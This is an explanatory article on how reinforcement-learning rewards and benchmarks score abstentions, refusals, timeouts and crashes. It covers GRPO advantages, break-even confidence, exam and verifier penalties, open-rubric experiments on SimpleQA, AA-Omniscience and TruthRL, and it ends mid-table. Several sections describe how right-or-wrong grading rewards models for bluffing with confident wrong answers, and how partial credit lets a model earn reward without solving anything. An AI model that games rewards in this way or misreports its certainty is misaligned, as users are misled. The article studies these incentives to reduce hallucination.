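# How reward functions should score timeouts, crashes, refusals and "I don't know"

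## What a non-answer is and how its score shapes training

Developers train language models partly by reinforcement learning. The model produces outputs, a program called the reward function gives each one a number, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Scoring is simplest when every output is right or wrong, but many are non-answers, which contain nothing to mark right or wrong. A model may say that it does not know, decline the request, run out of time, or crash the software it is working in. The reward function must still handle these outputs, and how it does so helps determine whether the model learns to guess, stall, give up or report its uncertainty.

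Take the prompt "How many prime numbers are there below 10,000? You may run Python code." Five attempts by the same model could end like this:

- It answers 1,229, which is correct.
- It answers 1,231, which is wrong.
- It answers "I don't know."
- It starts counting by hand and hits the maximum output length somewhere in the four thousands.
- It runs a program that fills the machine's memory, and the session dies before any answer appears.

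A checker that compares the final answer with 1,229 can score the first two outputs, but the other three need a separate rule.

### Kinds of non-answer

"I don't know" is an abstention, meaning the model declines because it is unsure. In a refusal, the model declines because it judges the request unsafe or not allowed, whether or not it knows the answer. The two can have identical wording. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses matched prompts built from templates, such as a request for somebody's phone number. A fictional person has no number for the model to know, whereas a real person may well have a private number that the model should withhold.

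Papers use "refusal" and "abstention" differently. *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024) divides refusals into cases where the model cannot answer and cases where it should not, while the survey *Know Your Limits* (2024) calls both "abstention". For scoring, it is more useful to keep the two terms separate, because the right score for an abstention depends on how likely the model was to be correct, while the right score for a refusal depends on the harm that compliance would have done.

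Safety refusals and knowledge-based refusals are less distinct inside the models. Son and colleagues compared six models' internal activations on prompts that the models declined and near-identical prompts that they answered. The shift toward declining pointed in similar directions for both kinds of refusal, with a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the most aligned layer (1 would mean the same direction). A classifier trained to spot safety refusals also identified knowledge-based ones with 80 to 86% accuracy, but one trained on knowledge-based refusals identified safety refusals with only 58 to 63% accuracy, not far above chance. So a reward aimed at one kind of refusal may also affect the other. The researchers' fine-tuning results hint at this, since models that learned safety refusals first and knowledge-based refusals second lost general ability and gave fewer correct answers, while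 the reverse order largely avoided the damage.

Truncation means cutting an output off at a limit on length, steps or time before the model has finished. A timeout is truncation at a time limit. In a crash, the software around the model fails, and the cause matters. The prime counter crashed its own session by using too much memory. If the server had failed for unrelated reasons, the same blank result would be an infrastructure failure, meaning that a fault in the servers, graders or containers (the isolated environments in which models run code) spoiled the run and the model did not cause it.

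Even a plain "I don't know" gets its intended score only if the grader recognises it. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, compared automatic graders with hand-checked labels on 240 randomly chosen replies. A language-model grader agreed with the labels on 97.1% of the replies. A fixed program, which looked for abstention phrases in the first sentence and matched answers against a list, agreed on 83.8%. In training, a grader that misses an abstention usually scores it as a wrong answer, whatever score the designers intended.

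### How a reward changes a language model

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token and draws one at random according to those probabilities, so the same prompt can yield different outputs. In reinforcement learning, the trainer samples several outputs to the same prompt, scores them, and adjusts the model's parameters to make the higher-scoring ones more probable.

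The standard recipe is the policy gradient. For each output, the algorithm computes the direction in which to change the parameters so as to raise the logarithm of that output's probability. It multiplies this direction by a number called the advantage, which measures how much better than expected the output was, and takes a small step along the total:

change in parameters ∝ sum over outputs of (advantage × gradient of log-probability)

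A positive advantage makes the output more likely next time and a negative one makes it less likely.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the score comes from an automatic check, such as comparing the output with a known answer or running a test suite. The simplest version, which *SCOPE-RL* (2026) writes out, gives 1 if the final answer matches the reference and 0 otherwise. A wrong number, an honest "I don't know" and a server crash therefore all score 0.

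The advantage needs a baseline, some idea of what "expected" means. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the usual method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which takes the baseline from the other outputs for the same prompt:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

This is the group-relative advantage, though some variants skip the division. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that when the reward depends only on the final outcome, every token of an output gets the same advantage. If a truncated output scores badly, training makes any sound early reasoning in it less likely too.

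Suppose a group of four responses to the prime-counting prompt contains one correct answer, two wrong ones and one "I don't know". The table shows the advantages under two rules. The first gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. The second, a ternary reward, gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer.

| Output | Reward, rule 1 | Advantage, rule 1 | Reward, ternary | Advantage, ternary |
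|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,229 (correct) | 1 | +1.73 | +1 | +1.51 |
| 1,231 (wrong) | 0 | −0.58 | −1 | −0.90 |
| 1,217 (wrong) | 0 | −0.58 | −1 | −0.90 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | +0.30 |

Under rule 1 the group's mean reward is 0.25, with a standard deviation of 0.43. Under the ternary rule the mean is −0.25, with a standard deviation of 0.83. The abstention earns 0 under both rules, but rule 1 discourages it because 0 is below the mean, while the ternary rule reinforces it because 0 is above the mean. The effect of a zero reward depends on what the other outputs in the group earned, so the ternary rule doesn't always favour abstaining. If one of the two wrong outputs had been correct, the group's mean would have been +0.25 and the abstention's advantage −0.30.

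Now suppose the model cannot solve the problem, and the group holds three wrong answers and one "I don't know". Rule 1 gives all four outputs 0. Every reward equals the average and the standard deviation is zero, so the formula becomes zero divided by zero. Standard implementations then set all the advantages to 0, and the prompt contributes nothing to the update. A developer would like the model to admit ignorance on such a question, but rule 1 does not encourage it to. The ternary rule gives the abstention an advantage of +1.73. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point with a group of two.

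Uniform groups, in which every output gets the same score, are common. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) gives their expected share as p^G + (1 − p)^G, where p is each output's probability of scoring 1 and G is the number of outputs in a group. With eight outputs, that share is under 1% when p is 0.5 and 43% when p is 0.1. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) reports that 69% of groups were uniform in a training run on grade-school mathematics with groups of four. Giving non-answers their own score makes the scores differ within some of these groups, which can help or harm training.

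### Six things to do with a non-answer

| Treatment | What it means for the model |
|---|---|
| Score it as wrong | A guess can only help, since a wrong answer costs no more than a non-answer. |
| Score it below wrong | Any answer at all beats a non-answer, so it pays to hand in something before the limit. |
| Score it above wrong | Stopping pays whenever success is unlikely enough. |
| Give partial credit | Unfinished work earns something, so it pays to produce more of whatever the grader counts, such as tests passed. |
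| Mask it (leave it out of the update) | The training step neither reinforces nor discourages the output. |
| Retry it | A fresh run takes its place, so the failure costs computing time and leaves no mark on the score. |

The default nearly everywhere is to score a non-answer as wrong. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) reviewed popular benchmarks and found that the vast majority grade answers as either right or wrong, typically counting abstentions as wrong. Some experiments give abstentions their own score but still count truncated replies as errors, and *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) did this for both empty and truncated replies. Counting truncation as an error is defensible, since a model that runs past its length limit has failed the task.

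Scoring a non-answer as 0 is much harder to defend when the infrastructure failed. Suppose a group has three correct answers and one run that a faulty server killed. Without the failure, all four runs would probably have scored the same, and the group would have changed nothing. If the failed run is scored as 0, its tokens get an advantage of −1.73, and the update pushes the model away from whatever it was writing when the server went down. Masking and retrying both avoid this, but they also spare the model a penalty when its own code caused the crash, unless somebody can tell the two cases apart. Masking truncated outputs also removes a direct pressure to finish in time.

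Partial credit lets a model earn reward for something no checker has confirmed, without solving anything. This risk is not limited to non-answers. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) study models that judge whether a program is buggy. They note that a reward might give credit for a well-formed counterexample even when the check rejects it, and they class this with giving credit for "I don't know".

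### The break-even confidence

How far above "wrong" should an abstention score? The answer takes a line of algebra. Let a correct answer score c, an abstention a and a wrong answer w, with c greater than w. If the model has probability p of being right, answering earns on average

p × c + (1 − p) × w

and abstaining earns a for certain. Answering pays when the first amount exceeds the second. Subtracting w from both sides gives p × (c − w) > a − w, and so

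p > (a − w) / (c − w).

The right-hand side is the break-even confidence.

| Correct / abstain / wrong | Calculation | Answer when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 / 0 / 0 | (0 − 0) / (1 − 0) | 0% |
| 1 / 0 / −1 | (0 + 1) / (1 + 1) | 50% |
| 1 / 0 / −3 | (0 + 3) / (1 + 3) | 75% |

Only differences between scores appear in the formula. Adding the same constant to all three scores doesn't change those differences, and multiplying all three by the same positive number scales the top and bottom equally. For example, adding 3 to each score in 1 / 0 / −3 gives 4 / 3 / 0, and dividing by 4 gives 1 / 0.75 / 0, which has the same break-even of 75%. Kalai and colleagues use this equivalence when they replace a penalty of 3 for errors with a 75% credit for abstaining. Similarly, a rule that gives +1 for a correct answer and −1 for everything else is equivalent to 1 / 0 / 0, so it makes every guess worthwhile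 despite the penalty.

The equivalence holds exactly in GRPO, because subtracting the group average removes any constant added to the rewards and dividing by the standard deviation removes any scale factor. In variants without the division, scaling up the rewards acts like a larger training step and doesn't change the break-even point.

The formula also works for a truncation or crash that the model could have avoided by answering early; a is then the score of that failure. If the failure scores below a wrong answer, a − w is negative and so is the break-even confidence, which means answering early is the better choice however low the model's confidence is.

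Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, object to the ternary reward because it fixes the break-even at 50% however hard the question is. The objection seems misplaced, because difficulty already enters through p, the probability of answering correctly. The break-even expresses how bad an error is compared with an abstention, and that need not vary with difficulty. Their remedy also keeps the break-even at 50%, since the abstention reward they derive, 1 − 2p, equals the average reward for answering, 2p − 1, when p = 50%. It changes only how strongly the reward favours answering above that point and abstaining below it.

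Chow (1970) derived this rule in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* for pattern recognition systems that could reject an input instead of classifying it. The system rejects an input whenever the probability of the most likely class falls below a threshold. Many authors call the break-even confidence Chow's threshold. If the probabilities are exactly right, the rule gives the fewest errors for any given share of rejections.

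Real systems have to estimate those probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (Fumera, Roli and Giacinto, 2000) showed that when the estimates contain errors, a separate threshold for each class can do better than a single one. In a test on recognising crops in satellite-style images of farmland, multiple thresholds did better at every rejection rate plotted. But the researchers chose the thresholds on the same test data, so the size of that advantage is hard to trust. Even so, a break-even of 75% is less useful when the estimate compared with it is inaccurate.

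Bottman and Oblomkov tested the threshold corresponding to this break-even on small models in seven conditions, including one that used grade-school mathematics and rewarded "I don't know". No run collapsed when honest attempts had the higher expected reward. For the mathematics task, collapse meant answering at most a fifth of the test problems. Runs below the threshold tended to collapse, though some didn't because the model's success rate rose above it during training. However, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) proved in *Abstention as an Action* that under certain conditions gradient training can drift into abstaining even on questions well above the threshold.

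### Coverage, selective risk and calibration

Statisticians call the general problem selective prediction. A system may decline some cases, and the goal is to measure how well it chooses which ones. Coverage is the share of questions the model answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. A model can easily perfect coverage alone by answering everything, or selective risk alone by answering almost nothing.

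OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* gives figures for two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The smaller GPT-5 model abstained on 52%, got 22% right and 26% wrong. The older o4-mini abstained on 1%, got 24% right and 75% wrong. The three scoring rules rank them very differently:

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 48% | 99% |
| Selective risk | 54% | 76% |
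| Average score, 1 / 0 / 0 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Average score, 1 / 0 / −1 | −0.04 | −0.51 |
| Average score, 1 / 0 / −3 | −0.56 | −2.01 |

o4-mini is slightly ahead on plain accuracy, but any non-trivial penalty for errors puts the GPT-5 model ahead. Both models score below zero under either penalty, so a program that answered "I don't know" to every question would beat them with a score of 0. A model scores above zero only if the share of its answers that are correct exceeds the break-even confidence, and the GPT-5 model got only 46% of its answers right.

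For a fixed estimate of confidence, raising the threshold generally lowers both risk and coverage. A better estimate can improve both. Terven and colleagues trained a separate selector to decide which of a 14-billion-parameter model's answers to release, without changing the answers themselves. On TriviaQA, a trivia benchmark, a filter based on the model's own confidence had 20.2% coverage and a 23.0% error rate among released answers. The selector raised coverage to 30.9% and lowered the error rate to 14.5%. On a second dataset, NQ-Open, the selector also beat the filter but scored worse than never answering.

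A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Without calibration, a sensible penalty for wrong answers doesn't work as intended. For example, if a correct answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −3, answering is worthwhile only above 75% confidence. A model that is 80% confident in answers that are right only 60% of the time will therefore answer, and lose 0.6 points per question on average. Proper scoring rules train calibration directly because they give the highest average reward for reporting one's true belief.

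A model needs more than calibration to abstain well. A model that is right on 60% of all questions and reports 60% every time is perfectly calibrated, but it has no way of choosing which questions to skip. The model must also act on its reported confidence, which is a separate skill. Moon showed 12 checkpoints of small open models a candidate answer and its probability of being correct, stated a scoring rule, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. The checkpoints averaged 0.037 on a measure where following the rule exactly scores 1 and ignoring its threshold scores 0.

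## SimpleQA with the cost of a wrong answer stated in the question

A test-taker can use a break-even confidence only if they know how answers are scored. Exam papers print their marking rules, but most language-model benchmarks leave theirs out of the prompt, so the model isn't told the penalty for a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues added the rule to SimpleQA questions and measured how the results changed. Penalties for wrong answers are much older than language models. Two earlier uses, in school exams and in contests between program-checking tools, help explain the design.

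### Penalties in exams

A candidate who knows nothing can still get about one question in k right on a multiple-choice paper with k options per question. The classic correction for guessing takes those marks back:

score = R − W / (k − 1)

R is the number of right answers, W is the number of wrong ones, and blanks score zero. A blind guess among k options gains 1 mark with probability 1/k and loses 1/(k − 1) with probability (k − 1)/k, so its expected score is 1/k − 1/k = 0. With five options, the penalty for a wrong answer is a quarter of a mark.

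Guessing still raises the expected score of anyone with a little knowledge. A candidate who can rule out one of five options has a 1 in 4 chance of guessing correctly from the rest, so a guess gains 1/4 − (3/4 × 1/4) = 1/16 of a mark on average. A cautious candidate may leave the question blank because a guess has a 3 in 4 chance of losing a quarter of a mark. That candidate scores lower on average than an equally knowledgeable one who guesses, so the total partly measures willingness to take risks.

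The SAT, the American college admissions test, dropped its quarter-mark penalty for wrong answers in 2016. OpenAI's 2025 preprint on hallucination lists other exams that penalise wrong answers or used to, including India's JEE, NEET and GATE and earlier versions of the American AP and GRE tests.

The correction doesn't work well for questions without listed options. Someone guessing a birthday has 365 possible dates, so the formula sets the penalty at 1/364 of a mark. Blind guessing then scores zero on average, as intended, but a wrong answer loses almost nothing. For free-text questions, the penalty has to be based on a judgement of how much harm an error does.

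### SV-COMP's points for program verifiers

SV-COMP is a yearly contest for software verifiers, which are tools that try to establish whether a program has some property, such as never using memory it has already released. A verifier reports "true" if it concludes that the property holds and "false" if it finds a violation. Beyer and Strejček (2026), in *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)*, give the points, which have been essentially the same since 2021:

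| Verifier's result | If correct | If wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "True" (the property holds) | +2 | −32 |
| "False" (the program violates it) | +1 | −16 |
| Anything else | 0 | 0 |

"True" earns double because proving a program correct is usually harder than finding a bug in it. The penalty for a wrong "true" is also double, so both verdicts have the same break-even confidence of about 94% (32/34 = 16/17). One wrong proof cancels sixteen correct ones. The *Call for Participation* for SV-COMP 2024 explains that a single correct answer should not make up for a wrong one, and that a tool answering at random should end up with a negative total.

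Those rules count a crash, a timeout or running out of memory as "unknown", the same result as when a verifier reports that it cannot decide. All of them score 0. In 2026 each verifier had 15 minutes of processor time and 15 GB of memory per task. For a verifier about to hit the limit, scoring 0 is far better than guessing a verdict and probably scoring −16 or −32. Using the full 15 minutes on a hopeless task doesn't hurt its ranking either, because the processor time that settles ties is counted only on tasks that earned points.

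Developers of verifiers know these points in advance and can design their tools for them. A language model is used on many tests and by many users, and the right penalty for an error differs between them.

### Why accuracy grading rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues trace many of a model's errors to pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. Their proof turns the model into a classifier. Given a statement, the classifier calls it valid if the model assigns it a probability above a certain cutoff. The test set is half valid statements and half randomly chosen errors. The proof then links the model's error rate when it writes to the classifier's error rate:

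errors in generated text ≥ 2 × classification errors − (number of valid statements / number of errors) − calibration gap

The calibration gap is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to statements above the cutoff and their share of the training distribution. Pretraining tends to keep this gap small. The ratio is also small when there are many ways to be wrong, as with birthdays, where each person has 364 wrong dates. So a model that cannot tell true birthdays from false ones will often write false ones, even if its training text contained no mistakes.

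The proof gives a rough minimum error rate for facts with no pattern to learn, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The bound applies to calibrated pretrained models. Later training can push the error rate below it by teaching the model to abstain, since a model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors.

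Accuracy grading works against that lesson, because a wrong answer scores no lower than an abstention. The formal proof that guessing beats abstaining assumes only a finite list of plausible answers that includes a correct one. Their chances of being correct then add up to at least 1, so at least one answer has a chance above zero, and giving it scores better on average than abstaining. This holds whatever the model believes, so game theorists would call guessing a dominant strategy. A guessed birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so a model that guesses on 3,650 unknown birthdays can expect about ten more marks than an otherwise identical model that says it doesn't know.

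Such scores affect training even when the benchmark is not the reward, because developers use them to choose between datasets, algorithms and finished models. A method that replaces wrong answers with abstentions can look worse if it also loses a few right answers.

Kalai and colleagues surveyed ten benchmarks from four prominent leaderboards and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The nine included GPQA and MMLU-Pro, which are multiple-choice tests; SWE-bench, which runs software tests on a model's bug fixes; and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions. The exception was WildBench, where a grader model scores replies to real user requests from 1 to 10. Its rubric could still score "I don't know" at 3 or 4, as a reply that doesn't help, which is lower than the 5 or 6 it could give a fair answer containing factual errors.

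Humanity's Last Exam also reports calibration error, but this can be low even when a model gives false answers. A model that answers every question wrongly and states 0% confidence each time has a calibration error of zero.

The survey covered only ten benchmarks, deliberately chosen for their prominence, in June 2025. Less prominent tests sometimes give more credit for abstaining. For example, BBQ, a test of social bias, contains many questions whose correct answer is that the text doesn't contain enough information. The survey therefore supports only the claim that the scores developers advertised most gave them little reason to teach models to abstain.

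### Putting the rule in the prompt

The obvious fix is to penalize wrong answers, but it is hard to agree on the size of the penalty because some errors are more serious than others. Inventing a lift's weight limit, for example, is usually worse than inventing the meaning of an acronym. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models rank a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one, but don't quantify the differences.

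Kalai and colleagues propose an "open rubric", which states the scoring rule alongside each question. A model can then guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high, so one model can in principle do best under every penalty. If the rule is hidden, whether a cautious or a bold model scores higher depends on the penalty. The researchers also want these rules added to established benchmarks, including SWE-bench, because a few specialised hallucination tests have little influence compared with the main leaderboards.

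The prompt can state the rule as a penalty for errors or as the equivalent credit for abstaining. Penalties of 1, 3 and 9 correspond to credits of 50%, 75% and 90%. (OpenAI's preprint lists a penalty of 2 beside the 75% threshold, but the penalty should be 3.) The main experiment used the abstention wording because it makes the incentive easier to follow, and a small comparison suggested that the penalty wording gave similar results.

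Kalai and colleagues tested how much an instruction can change the results of two OpenAI models, o4-mini and the smaller GPT-5 model. OpenAI's earlier figures had put o4-mini slightly ahead on accuracy despite its far higher error rate. The researchers ran both models again on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions, first with no scoring rule and then with an instruction saying that only correct answers earn credit, so the model should always make its best guess.

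| | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, rule hidden | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, rule hidden | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

GPT-5-mini went from behind to ahead. Its lower accuracy under the hidden rule had come from holding back guesses.

GPT-5-mini also seems to have withheld the answers it was more likely to get wrong. When told to guess, it answered a further 61.7% of the questions, but the share of all questions it answered correctly rose by only 5.8 percentage points. If its other answers stayed much the same, about 9% of the extra guesses were right, compared with 43% of the answers it had volunteered under the hidden rule.

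### Four models and a consistency check

The main experiment tested whether a stated rule would make developers more willing to adopt a technique that reduces hallucination. It used Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, all with default settings in February 2026.

The technique was a consistency check. The model answered each question twice, independently, and then judged whether the two answers agreed. It gave the first answer if they did and abstained if they didn't. The rationale is that a model tends to repeat facts it knows, while its made-up answers tend to vary.

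The researchers ran the models with and without this check, first on the plain questions and then with the rule stated at penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. At a penalty of 0, they told the model never to abstain, so the second step picked the better of the two answers instead. GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, graded the answers. The table gives the average score per question. A correct answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0, and an error loses the penalty.

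| Model | Rule hidden, penalty 0 | Rule hidden, penalty 1 | Rule stated, penalty 0 | Rule stated, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| with check | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| with check | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| with check | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.14 |
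| with check | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.17 |

The check lowered every model's ordinary accuracy, shown in the first column. When wrong answers had a penalty of 1, it raised every model's score, whether or not the prompt stated the rule. All these differences were statistically significant.

Subtracting the second column from the first gives each model's error rate under the hidden rule, which makes the trade easier to see:

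| Model | Errors without check | Errors with check | Errors avoided | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 28% | 9% | 19 points | 10 points |
| GPT-5 | 44% | 14% | 30 points | 7 points |
| Grok 4 | 47% | 15% | 32 points | 13 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30% | 20% | 10 points | 3 points |

With the check, Gemini 3 Pro loses 10 correct answers but avoids 19 errors, which is worthwhile once the penalty for an error is a little over half a mark. A smaller penalty is enough for the other three models. A developer who ranks models by accuracy would reject the check for all four.

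Stating the penalty also helped without the check. At a penalty of 1, it raised Grok 4's score from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18, with smaller gains for the other two models. But the check alone did about as well or better, and stating the penalty as well added only 0.02 to 0.05. Most of the improvement came from the check, which gave the model better evidence about whether it knew the answer.

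Kalai and colleagues point out that with the rule stated, the check helps at every penalty, including zero, so a developer no longer has to choose between accuracy and fewer hallucinations. At a penalty of zero, though, the check never abstains. It only chooses between two answers, so a gain of 0.01 or 0.02 from the second attempt is not surprising. The check also needs two answers and a comparison, while the baseline needs one answer, and the scores don't account for the extra computation. The third column still shows that a system that adapts to the stated rule need not lose accuracy for being able to abstain.

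### Negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9

The models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not nearly enough. Without the check, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, which is worse than a program that replied "I don't know" to all 4,326 questions would have done.

A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the model's answers were right, although the prompt had told it to answer only if it was more than 75% confident. Kalai and colleagues call this overconfidence, but the same score could also come from a failure to apply the rule. The small open models Moon tested mostly ignored a stated threshold even when the prompt supplied the probability of being right, so a large model might estimate its chances well and still answer too often.

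Applying a penalty of 3 to the hidden-rule answers that passed the consistency check gives scores of about 0.34 for Gemini 3 Pro, zero for GPT-5, −0.1 for Grok 4 and −0.26 for Claude Opus 4.5. These scores are calculated from rounded figures. Gemini 3 Pro therefore did much better at this penalty when it compared two answers without being told the penalty than when it was told the penalty and answered once. This suggests that it had usable information about its own reliability, but that stating the penalty in the prompt was not enough to make it use that information.

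### What a stated rule cannot test

People who ask a chatbot about a medicine or a train time don't state a penalty for wrong answers, and Kalai and colleagues accept that hidden scoring rules are closer to ordinary use. A test with hidden penalties suited to each question could also check whether a model recognises which mistakes are serious, which it doesn't need to do when the penalty is stated. A model could do well on tests with stated penalties and still bluff when no penalty is mentioned.

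The three categories are also crude. "Probably 1912, but I'm not certain" is more useful than "I don't know" and less misleading than a flat "1912", yet the grader has to file it as correct, wrong or no answer. The same problem arises when an answer leaves out a doubtful detail, since "sometime in autumn" may be the most honest answer to a question about a date. The rule also doesn't distinguish a date that is one day out from one that is a century out, or specify how to score a long biography that contains a single false sentence. OpenAI's preprint calls the division into correct, wrong and "I don't know" a "false trichotomy", but argues that it still improves on a scheme with no place for "I don't know".

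The experiment also changed only prompts and scoring. None of the four models was trained on the penalties, so the results can't show whether training on such a rule, as TruthRL does, would produce a model that abstains sensibly. The claim about developers is also untested. The results show that adopting the check would raise a model's score under an open rubric, but whether companies would change their models in response depends on which leaderboards they care about.

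### AA-Omniscience

One public leaderboard already penalizes wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from the AI benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, tests models on 6,000 factual questions covering 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Models get no search tools and are prompted to answer only if they are confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. The prompt does not include the size of the penalty for a wrong answer.

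The score is

100 × (correct − wrong) / all questions

which is the ternary reward of +1, 0 and −1, with its break-even of 50%. A fourth category, "partially correct", covers answers that are right but not precise enough, such as 25 when the question asked for 24.8. These also score 0, so a vague answer costs nothing but earns no more than silence.

At launch in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, and Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8. A model that abstained on every question would have scored zero and placed fourth. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but say it hardly arises in practice, since even the model that abstained most attempted 42% of the questions, and the next attempted 65%. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting tied for the highest accuracy, 39%, but scored below zero because it gave a wrong answer, rather than abstaining, on 81% of the questions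 it didn't get right. Within weeks Google's Gemini 3 Pro took the lead with 13 points, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*.

Scores have risen a great deal since then. At the start of November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranked Gemini 4 Carbon first with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The new version drops questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so models have probably improved more since 2025 than the rise in scores shows.

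The models at the top of the table show the same pattern as o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, at a much higher level. Claude Fable 5.1 has the best accuracy, 68%, but scores lower than Gemini 4 Carbon because it gives more wrong answers. Fable's score of 46 implies that it got about 22% of the questions wrong. Gemini gives a wrong answer to only 11% of the questions it doesn't get right. Together with its score of 54, that implies about 59% correct and 5% wrong, with the rest abstentions and partial answers.

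The gap would widen with a larger penalty for errors. With a penalty of 3 points instead of 1, the same answers would give Gemini 4 Carbon about 45 and Claude Fable 5.1 about 2. With a penalty of 9, Carbon would score roughly 17 and Fable about −130. Either model might answer differently if those penalties were in the prompt.

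## TruthRL: rewarding "I don't know" above a wrong answer

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured how a right-or-wrong training reward affects how often models abstain. They trained four open models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. A correct answer earned 1, and anything else, including "I don't know", earned 0. After training, they tested the models on unanswerable questions, such as word problems with a missing number.

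Abstention fell for every model on all three test sets. On one set of unanswerable word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained on 30% before training and 8% after. Across all models and test sets, abstention rates after training ranged from 0 to 16%, even though the prompt told the models to say "I don't know" if they didn't know.

Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, which OpenAI's o3-mini wrote by, for example, deleting or blurring a key condition. Only "I don't know" earned a reward of 1 on these problems. On similar test problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained 90% of the time, compared with 2% after ordinary training, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct abstained 75% of the time, compared with 0%. The 1.5-billion-parameter model barely changed until unanswerable problems made up 30% of its training data. Accuracy on solvable problems mostly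 fell by 0 to 5 percentage points, but it fell by up to 10 points on a set of 40 competition problems.

This remedy teaches a model to spot broken questions. It doesn't reward the model for recognising its own limits, because "I don't know" still earns 0 on a solvable problem that is too hard for it. The evidence that the skill carries over to factual questions is also weak. Qwen2.5-7B's abstention rate on unanswerable factual questions ("Where are all aliens located?") rose from 1% to 94%, but the tests included no answerable factual questions, so a model that declined every factual question would have done just as well.

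### Two reward rules and a group of two

TruthRL, the method that Wei and colleagues developed at Meta and the University of Virginia, rewards abstention on ordinary questions, so nobody has to label any of them unanswerable. The researchers compared two rules:

| Reward | Correct | "I don't know" | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Ternary | +1 | 0 | −1 |

TruthRL gives the example of a group of two outputs to the same question, one an abstention and the other a fabricated answer. The binary rule provides no learning signal for this group, as in the prime-counting group with no correct answer, but the ternary rule gives the abstention an advantage of +1 and the fabrication −1.

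If a correct answer replaces the fabrication, it gets +1 and the abstention gets −1 under either rule. The binary rule therefore discourages abstention whenever a group contains a correct answer, and never encourages it.

Wei and colleagues call groups that contain only wrong answers and abstentions "pro-abstention", and groups with an abstention and at least one correct answer "anti-abstention". During training with the ternary rule, the share of abstentions rose in pro-abstention groups and fell in anti-abstention groups. The second label is slightly too simple, because an abstention loses only if correct answers outnumber wrong ones, which corresponds to the 50% break-even confidence. In the earlier prime-counting group, which had one correct answer and two wrong ones, the abstention still gained.

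### Results on four benchmarks

In the main experiments, Wei and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on CRAG, a set of factual questions that come with web pages to consult. They tested both models on CRAG, NaturalQuestions, HotpotQA and MuSiQue, with and without retrieved documents. HotpotQA and MuSiQue questions require combining several facts. A larger Llama model graded the answers.

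The table shows Llama's results on CRAG with retrieval, in percent. R-Tuning trains a model to imitate "I don't know" answers on questions it failed in all 256 attempts. RLKF is an earlier reinforcement-learning method for declining unknown questions.

| Method | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 48.8 | 43.5 | 7.7 | 5.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 50.7 | 49.3 | 0.0 | 1.4 |
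| R-Tuning | 48.4 | 33.1 | 18.5 | 15.2 |
| RLKF | 49.5 | 30.6 | 19.9 | 18.9 |
| Binary reward | 60.3 | 39.5 | 0.2 | 20.8 |
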